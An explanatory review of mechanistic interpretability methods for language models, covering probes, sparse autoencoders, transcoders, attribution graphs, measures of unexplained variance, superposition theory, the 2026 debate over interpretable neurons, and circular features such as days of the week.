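# Where and why interpretability methods lose precision on neural networks

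## What does it mean for an interpretability method to lose precision?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. An automatic training process sets the constants in those steps, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can print every intermediate number, but hardly any of those numbers mean anything to a reader. Mechanistic interpretability, a part of this field, tries to work out which algorithms the numbers carry out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) surveys its uses on language models, which include detecting false statements from a model's internal state and removing components that produce toxic text.

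Interpretability methods produce accounts of a network, such as that a certain pattern of numbers represents French text, or that a few dozen components together compute an acronym. Precision is how closely an account matches what the network represents or computes, on a stated test. A method loses precision when the match gets worse, because the account leaves out part of what the network does or describes something the network does not do. The test matters because the same account can do well on one test and badly on another.

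### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and much later work uses their description of it. The stream starts as a fixed vector for the token at that position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, another linear map turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

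The components that read from the stream and add to it are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head's attention pattern is a set of weights that determines which positions it reads from, and a separate linear map determines what information it moves. An MLP works on one position at a time. It takes many weighted sums of the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero), and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. Each of its hidden units is an MLP neuron.

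The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the stream passes on the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. The stream also has no natural axes, because rotating it, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is little reason to expect the 512th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

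Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and may use, such as "this text is French". Activations are the numbers that the network produces inside itself while processing an input. Most methods assume that each feature has a direction of its own in the space of activations, and that an activation vector h is roughly a sum of these directions:

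h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Many MLP neurons don't match a single feature but are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that directions that don't overlap at all can also produce polysemantic neurons, if they lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

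### Three families of method

The simplest method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have named in advance. A linear probe computes

ŷ = v · h + b

where training chooses the vector v and the number b so that ŷ comes out high for French text and low for the rest. All it needs is labelled examples. Its limit is that somebody has to think of the property first.

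A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such list. It learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and rebuilds each activation out of a few of them. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Uh + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c  (decoder)

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector z, nearly all of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent. The decoder multiplies every active latent by its direction, a column of D, and adds the results up to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

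‖h − ĥ‖² + S(z)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, although some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

A latent is only a candidate feature. The researcher chooses the length of z, so the size of a dictionary doesn't indicate how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues report that the release notes for Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, acknowledge that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

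Probes and SAEs describe what a network represents at some point. A circuit is meant to describe how the network gets from there to an output. It is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that MLP layers make circuits hard to trace in fine detail because an interpretable direction is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To get around this, they use a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder architecture as an SAE but tries to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its sparse latents can then stand in for the MLP's neurons.

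In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build on this to draw an attribution graph, which maps how active latents influence each other and the output on a single prompt. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". They start with transcoders trained for every MLP, using a cross-layer kind whose latents can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. They then run the model on the prompt and replace the MLPs with the transcoders. Because the transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, Ameisen and colleagues also add back, at every layer and token position, the exact difference between the MLP's output and the transcoders' output. These corrections become the graph's error nodes. With them, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt.

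Two sources of nonlinearity are left between one latent and the next: the attention patterns, and the denominators that rescale the stream before each layer. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they took on this prompt. After that, the influence of an earlier latent s on a later latent t is a plain product:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s → t) sums all the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A latent's incoming edges sum to its input before thresholding. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a simpler version with one transcoder per MLP and stress that these values are exact only under the freezing. The graph omits a latent's influence on where the attention heads read from.

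The raw graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand. For the acronym, three main paths appear, each leading from one of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents that promote its first letter to the output "DAG". Error nodes stay unlabelled. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there.

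### How much a result claims

A good probe score and a good attribution graph are both findings about a feature, but they support very different claims. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a six-level scale. The table lists the levels, each with an example for the feature "this text is French".

| Level | Claim | Evidence for it, in the French example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | Some decoder predicts "French" better than a guess made without the activations |
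| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to a stated tolerance | A linear probe tells French from other text almost without error |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction, up to sign and scale | The learned direction matches the true one, a check that needs known directions, as in synthetic data |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activation | The model continues French text as before after the swap |
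| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the direction makes the model drift out of French |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in fitting it | The account predicts what happens to the output after a new combination of parts is removed |

The levels need not be reached in order. A decoder can recover a feature's value without anyone knowing the feature's true direction, and a replacement can preserve a model's behaviour while computing it differently. Roughly, probes give evidence at the first two levels, SAEs are designed for identification, and transcoders are designed for substitution. Showing causal use requires an experiment that intervenes on the network.

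Hanna and Ameisen ran an experiment that passes at one level but fails at a higher one. They took 1,000 short children's stories, gave language models the opening sentence of each, and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories in which the model chose one of its four most common animals, usually 600 or more. Then they trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. On Meta's open model Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing among the four animals would score about 0.25. An earlier research group had taken this kind of result as a sign that the model plans its answer in advance.

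Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's last-token activations at all layers with the second's. If those activations determine the choice of animal, the second prompt's animal should now appear. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and mostly the original animal still appeared.

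So the information is accessible, but the evidence that the model uses it causally is weak. A probe could score this well by picking up the setting of the story, since a pond or a farmyard narrows down the animals. The failed swap doesn't prove that the activations play no part. It changed only one token position, so the model could still draw on the rest of the story, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might have to change together. The experiment does show that a probe's ability to predict the animal isn't enough to conclude that the model has decided on the animal at that position.

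### Measuring what is left over

Researchers have several ways to put a number on what an account misses. The most common one for dictionaries starts from the residual, h − ĥ, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study this residual under the name dark matter. The fraction of variance unexplained is

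FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than answering with the mean every time.

Another approach is to replace h with ĥ as the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. The model's loss, or cross-entropy, is higher when the model gives lower probability to the tokens that actually come next, so the rise in loss shows how much useful information the reconstruction dropped. Many papers convert this rise into a percentage called loss recovered by comparing it with the rise caused by deleting the activation. The percentage depends on whether deleting means replacing the activation with zeros or with its mean. Suppose the loss is 3.0 in the original model, 3.3 with the reconstruction, 9.0 with zeros, and 5.0 with the mean. The dictionary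 then recovers 95% of the loss relative to zeros and 85% relative to the mean. Shi and colleagues find both conventions in the literature.

For attribution graphs, the natural measure is the share of influence that passes through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edge weights, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one, and define a path's strength as the product of its edges. The replacement score is the share of total path strength, from input tokens to output, that runs through latents without passing through an error node. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring such graphs, and its replacement score counts only latents that the user has grouped, according to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), so the same graph can score lower there.

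The remaining measure is accuracy on new inputs. For a probe this means testing on examples outside its training set, ideally of a different kind. For a transcoder it means checking whether it still imitates the MLP accurately on unusual text, and sometimes it doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, a request in scrambled spelling and capitals for password-stealing software. The model refused, but they could not find out why because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A low average error on ordinary text did not reveal this problem. They note that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLP's and be inaccurate on other inputs.

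The published figures for how much of a language model remains unexplained can't be read as a single measure of progress, because they are fractions of different things and nobody has a formula for converting one into another. Shi and colleagues collect several. SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of activation variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. In an 18-layer research model, 39% of graph influence ran through error nodes. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs gave the researchers who made them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

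Variance measures how much the activations vary along a direction, which may not match how much that direction affects the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues in which the two differed widely. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues computed the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most raises the chance of the model producing that token now or later. They then split activation vectors for various concepts into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet in a task where the model had to name a category, swapping that part for the matching part of another concept put the other concept in the top five outputs on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, did so on 5%. The result comes from one self-published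 report on proprietary models, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Still, it shows that a dictionary could in principle rebuild 93% of the variance and miss most of what drives the output on a task.

An SAE can also explain most of the variance in activations while missing almost all of the directions they were built from. In a synthetic test reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. The count doesn't carry over to language models, because random directions lack the correlations one would expect in a real network.

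### Network, method or test

An interpretability method can do badly for three reasons. First, the network may not represent the property, or may represent it in a form the method cannot express, such as along a curve when the method looks for a straight direction. Second, the network may represent the property in a suitable form, but the method may fail to find it. Third, the test may measure the wrong thing, so the method's account of the network could be better or worse than its score indicates.

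In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned to predict moves in written records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known at every move. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, linear probes recovered the state of the board almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on coverage, which measures how well single latents or probes classify each property of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48. This shortfall is due to the SAE method, since the probes show that the information is present and linearly readable.

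The researchers also looked for 15 concepts of chess strategy, and on 6 of them the probes themselves fell below an F1 score of 0.95. The SAEs did worst on those concepts too. Here part of the blame plausibly belongs to the network, which may hold only a rough version of the concept. (A weak linear probe is not proof of that, because a nonlinear decoder might have done better.)

In a third result, a flaw in the test made SAE latents look successful. Latents at the first layer reconstructed the board with a score of 0.52, although probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces in a chess game are still on their starting squares, and anyone can guess those without following the game. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded such squares, the score fell to 0.01.

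Language models have no known board to check against, so the three are much harder to tell apart. For example, when Engels and colleagues compared ever larger SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the fraction of variance unexplained kept falling, but their fitted curve levels off at about 0.19. The cause may be the network, if its activations contain dense structure that no sparse dictionary can capture, or the method, since an SAE's encoder chooses its latents in one step that takes little compute and may choose badly. Engels and colleagues tried a slower and more careful search for the best latents, but it barely reduced the part of the error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict. This is evidence against the encoder being the main cause of that part. The search kept the dictionary's directions fixed, so it does not rule out the dictionary as a cause.

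## What does superposition do to a readout, and how much of the trouble does it explain?

For several years, superposition was the standard explanation for why neural networks are hard to interpret. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but since October 2026 researchers have openly disagreed about where in a trained transformer it applies and whether superposition was ever the main reason single neurons looked unintelligible.

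### Where the interference comes from

In matrix form, the sum of feature directions from the previous section is

h = Wf

Here f lists the values of d features, h has m entries, and column i of W is the direction wᵢ. A linear readout of feature i takes the dot product of h with some vector vᵢ. Leaving noise aside, Shi and colleagues split the result like this:

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

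The term with fᵢ is the signal and the sum is the interference. Suppose "this text is French" and "this text is a recipe" have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.2, and the readout for French is the French direction. An English recipe with a recipe value of 5 then gives a French reading of 1, the same as a text with a French value of 1 and a recipe value of 0. A vᵢ at right angles to the recipe direction would remove this interference. But when there are more features than dimensions, no set of readouts can remove all the interference for every feature.

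Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the two point in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear decoder can read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU readout of (f₁, f₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0), correct |
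| Only f₁ | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0), correct |
| Only f₂ | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1), correct |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0), wrong on both |

The ReLU readout has a mean squared error of p² on each feature. Dividing by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives the share of variance it explains:

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

That is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear readout of f₁ is p + h/2. Its R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is [p(1 − p)]² ÷ [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)], or exactly one half. Making the features rarer doesn't raise the R², because the linear readout of f₁ is off by about a half whenever f₂ is active alone, which happens about as often as f₁ is active.

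A linear readout can therefore score badly on a feature that the network represents. The problem arises mainly when the readout estimates the feature's value. A probe that only classifies the feature as active or inactive is less affected because it applies a threshold, which is a nonlinearity. In this example, the rule "f₁ is active if h is above 0.5" fails only when both features are active.

Training can arrive at this arrangement by itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of synthetic features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

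x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

One of the networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature counted for 0.7 times as much in the loss as the one before. Without a ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. It did the same with a ReLU when the features were usually active. When Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the ReLU network stored more than five, at first by putting pairs of them in exactly opposite directions. A negative bias helps by cancelling small positive interference, although it also shrinks the true values. The paper showed that superposition can happen in a trained network, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

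A nonlinear decoder can't recover information that the hidden vector h doesn't contain. For example, three unit feature directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have pairwise dot products of −½. If one feature is active, the other two readings are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, the directions sum to zero, so h is the same as when no feature is active and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

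### A thousand features in a hundred dimensions

However cleverly a network arranges its features, it can't push the total overlap below a certain floor. For directions of length 1,

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m, summed over all pairs i ≠ j

The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, which holds every dot product between two feature directions. Its diagonal consists of d ones, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero because h has only m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues all equal d/m, so it is at least m × (d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

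For 1,000 unit-length feature directions in 100 dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features must sum to at least 1,000 × 900 ÷ 100 = 9,000, or 9 per feature. If each feature's share is spread evenly over the other 999, each overlap is about 0.095, so the directions are about 85 degrees apart. Any one other feature therefore interferes little with a readout, but the readout can pick up interference from all 999.

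The harm from overlaps depends on how many features are active together. Suppose, as before, that each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the overlaps are as small as the bound allows, and the readout uses the direction of the feature being read, with a constant to correct the average. The interference then has a variance of 9p(1 − p), so its typical size is 3√(p(1 − p)), compared with a signal of 1 from an active feature.

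| Probability p that a feature is active | Features active at once, on average | Typical interference, against a signal of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.095 |

In the dense case, interference overwhelms the signal. When one feature in a thousand is active, a threshold at 0.5 produces almost no errors. In the middle row, 10 features are active and about 990 are inactive. Roughly 5% of the inactive features would cross the threshold by chance, giving more than 40 false alarms for the 10 active features.

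Without a threshold, sparsity does not improve the usual score. The error of this readout is nine times the feature's variance in every row, because the feature's variance shrinks along with the interference. Shi and colleagues also give a limit for the best linear readouts, which need not use the features' own directions. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the total error of these readouts is at least the variance of d − m features. Here that is 900 out of 1,000, so the best linear readouts explain at most 10% of the variance on average. The one half in the two-feature example is the same limit with d = 2 and m = 1.

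Real features aren't independent, which can help or hurt. Two features that hardly ever occur together can share a line with almost no interference. Features that often occur together may need clearly different directions. But Prieto and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that in toy models such features can also point in similar directions and help reconstruct each other.

### Storing features and computing with them

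The number of features that fit in a layer depends on the decoder. If at most k features are active at once, a single linear map that reads every such combination to a fixed accuracy needs a width that grows nearly as k², according to a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of active features that could have produced h, needs a width of only about k log(d/k) if W has suitable properties. Going from 10 to 100 active features therefore makes the required width nearly a hundred times larger for the linear map, but at most ten times larger for sparse optimisation. The total number of features matters much less because both widths depend on it only logarithmically.

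A transformer layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, and doesn't run a search of this kind. An interpretability method with a stronger decoder may therefore find features in the activations that the network's next layer can't recover. The opposite problem is more familiar, because the theorems assume that W is known, and nobody knows it for a trained language model.

The network also has to compute with its features, which takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about certain families of yes-or-no functions. Storing the answers to d′ such functions takes on the order of log d′ dimensions, but computing them with a network of fixed depth requires a width m for which m²/log m is at least on the order of d′. Ignoring constants, a million functions need about 20 dimensions for storage and a few thousand for computation.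 This is roughly because storage only needs directions that are far enough apart, whereas the weights of a computation must also specify which inputs go into which output, and a layer of width m has only about m² weights.

A network performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave a small example, a network that computed absolute values. In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a larger toy model that looked like a clear case. It received 100 inputs, mostly zero, and had to output the ReLU of each using 50 neurons. A network that used one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignored the other 50 would have an average loss of 0.0833. The trained model had a lower loss, so it seemed to be computing something about all 100 inputs.

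Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The toy model passes its inputs through a fixed random embedding, which mixes them slightly. They showed that this is equivalent to training the 50 neurons on a different target:

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

M is a matrix that leaks a little of every input into every output. With M set to zero, the model no longer beat the naive loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When a model trained with the leak was trained further without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive value, so the leak did more than help training. Up to a point, a larger M gave a lower loss. The neurons also lined up with the 50 strongest directions of M and mostly ignored the rest. The model seems to have gotten its advantage by fitting the leak.

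Bhagat and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer the model. Weights they built from M alone beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network. Their result removes what looked like one of the field's better examples of computation in superposition, but it is not evidence against computation in superposition in general. The toy model uses squared error, which is known to discourage superposition, and other losses may give different results.

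### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers came to believe in superposition more from looking at neurons than from theorems. In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Superposition therefore predicts polysemantic neurons, but observing them isn't enough to infer superposition.

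Chan (2024), in *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, warned against this and listed three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. One is the case already mentioned, in which features that don't overlap lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Chan's example is a small ReLU network that can multiply two numbers, x and y, by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find a neuron that fires when either is large and may call it polysemantic, even though the problem has exactly two dimensions and the features don't overlap.

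Features may also be nonlinear, and then no list of directions describes them. The network may also have no meaningful features for some task, if it memorises data in something like a dense binary code. Chan thought the known constructions of this kind were too contrived for training to produce, but did not rule out milder versions. Shi and colleagues add a more accidental cause, which Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. The random starting weights can put two features on one neuron even when there is room for both, and training sometimes leaves them there.

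If the features are merely rotated, some rotation of the activations gives each feature its own axis and removes the interference entirely, but no such rotation exists when there are more features than dimensions. Chan had no demonstration of polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and believed that superposition probably caused a good part of the polysemanticity people observed.

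### The dispute over single neurons

By early 2026 the case against neurons was already weaker than most people assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them directly to trace circuits. The open argument began in October with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long informal essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata, who helped produce the evidence that had persuaded the field, argues that the field misread it.

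In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons at the next layer. They took this as evidence that the network stored the car feature across unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now writes that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. The last layers of InceptionV1 were unusually hard to interpret, which the essay attributes to the architecture. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where larger ones had several for particular kinds of car.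 This counts against the idea that unrelated features share a neuron because the network is short of space, since the smallest networks would then have the most neurons that mix unrelated features.

The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, much of what looks polysemantic is a neuron whose first job has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

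The 90% figure is imprecise, as the essay acknowledges. It depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Somebody has to judge whether these responses amount to one job, and the explanation by outward growth makes it rather easy to decide that they do, since a short chain of associations can link almost any two responses. A stricter test would have people who don't know the hypothesis label the neurons.

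*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata, reports measurements that depend less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each MLP consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

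They then checked whether short descriptions of neurons predict anything. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is not very hard, since a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from random text. A more impressive result is that, for a neuron's strong firings, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

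The 2.9% is evidence against one form of superposition in this model, where each feature is spread thinly over a great many MLP neurons. If features were spread that way, much of the information would sit in weak activations, and deleting them should do more damage than it does. The result doesn't show that each surviving neuron has one meaning, because the experiment counts how many neurons matter on a token, not how many things each neuron stands for. It also doesn't test the residual stream.

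At the end of November, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons must be kept per token in each model. The share of neurons kept falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, to 21.5% in the largest, with 27 billion. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of non-MoE models, by factors ranging from 1.4 in IBM's Granite to 20.5 in Gemma 3.

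The reply also qualifies the original figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has one expert that is always on, and they left it untouched. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. In two other MoE models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model from the original study.

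None of this shows that neurons are polysemantic, because a larger model presumably represents more about each token and would need more neurons for that even if each neuron represented only one feature. The finding does limit how useful such single-feature neurons would be, since a person can't read a 286,000-part account of one token. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would give more direct evidence about superposition.

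Most work on polysemantic neurons studies what makes them fire, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, study what they add to the residual stream, which they read with a tool called the J-lens. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is involved in answering both a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of when this neuron fires, of the kind earlier studies relied on, doesn't mention the name.

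In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is probably the most direct evidence against superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, because it suggests that many of a neuron's unrelated inputs have a related output. The evidence depends on the J-lens reading the outputs correctly. Like the ablations, it concerns what individual neurons contribute, not whether a later layer can separate one contribution from everything else in the stream.

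All these results also depend on the text that researchers gave the models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The request is reasonable because safety researchers care most about unusual inputs.

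### What remains in the residual stream

The residual stream may well be full of superposition while the MLP neurons are mostly free of it. Linsefors (2026) argues for this view in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, at least for well-trained models near the limit of their capacity. Linsefors reasons that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors adds that a recent method for splitting a model's weights into separate components yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

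The neuron results lend this view some support. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and the bound above gives their output directions an average total squared overlap of at least 99 per neuron. So if nearly every neuron has its own function, the stream carries the outputs of far more functions than it has dimensions. This doesn't quite prove superposition, which also requires that the separate values can be read back out. Many neurons may add "John", for example, and a later layer may only need the total. The stream could therefore have far fewer features than neurons writing to it, and nobody has a good count of those features.

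The overlap still makes it hard to read a network from its weights. One neuron's direct influence on a later one depends on their virtual weight, which is the dot product between the direction the earlier neuron writes to the stream and the direction the later one reads from it. Because these directions overlap, two unrelated neurons usually have a nonzero virtual weight. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that the problem would remain even with a perfect list of features, because the features would still have to interact through the narrow stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found many virtual weights between latents that were never active together in millions of tokens.

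From the weights alone, a connection like that looks just like a working part of the network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) could tell the two apart in the toy model of *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, because a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit they had trained the model to implement. Turner and colleagues have since applied the idea to a one-layer transformer trained on text, scoring each virtual weight by how much it changes the output and by whether the change helps. Both measures need data as well as weights, so a connection that looks like interference on one body of text could still matter on another.

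## What goes wrong when a feature is not a single direction?

Probes and sparse dictionaries face a problem when a feature has no single direction for them to find. This problem is different from interference, which arises when too many directions share a space. People often call any such feature nonlinear, a word that covers three different cases.

A feature may fill a flat subspace of several dimensions, such as a plane. Linear readouts still work, but it takes more than one to determine the feature's value. Its values may instead lie along a curve or curved surface inside such a subspace. Linear readouts can still work, but a straight line between two values leaves the curve or surface and passes through points that may not mean anything. Or there may be no linear readout that recovers the feature. Shi and colleagues' example of two features in one dimension is a mild case because each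 still has a direction, while in more extreme cases the feature has no direction.

### The days of the week

The best-known example is a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open language models, arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. In an idealised version, day k (Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7) has the activation

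h = cos(2πk/7) u + sin(2πk/7) v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading along u | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reading along v | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 | 0.00 |

Days 1 and 6 have the same reading along u, as do two other pairs of days. Tilting the direction separates the days in each pair, but no single direction puts the days in calendar order. The two readings together identify every day.

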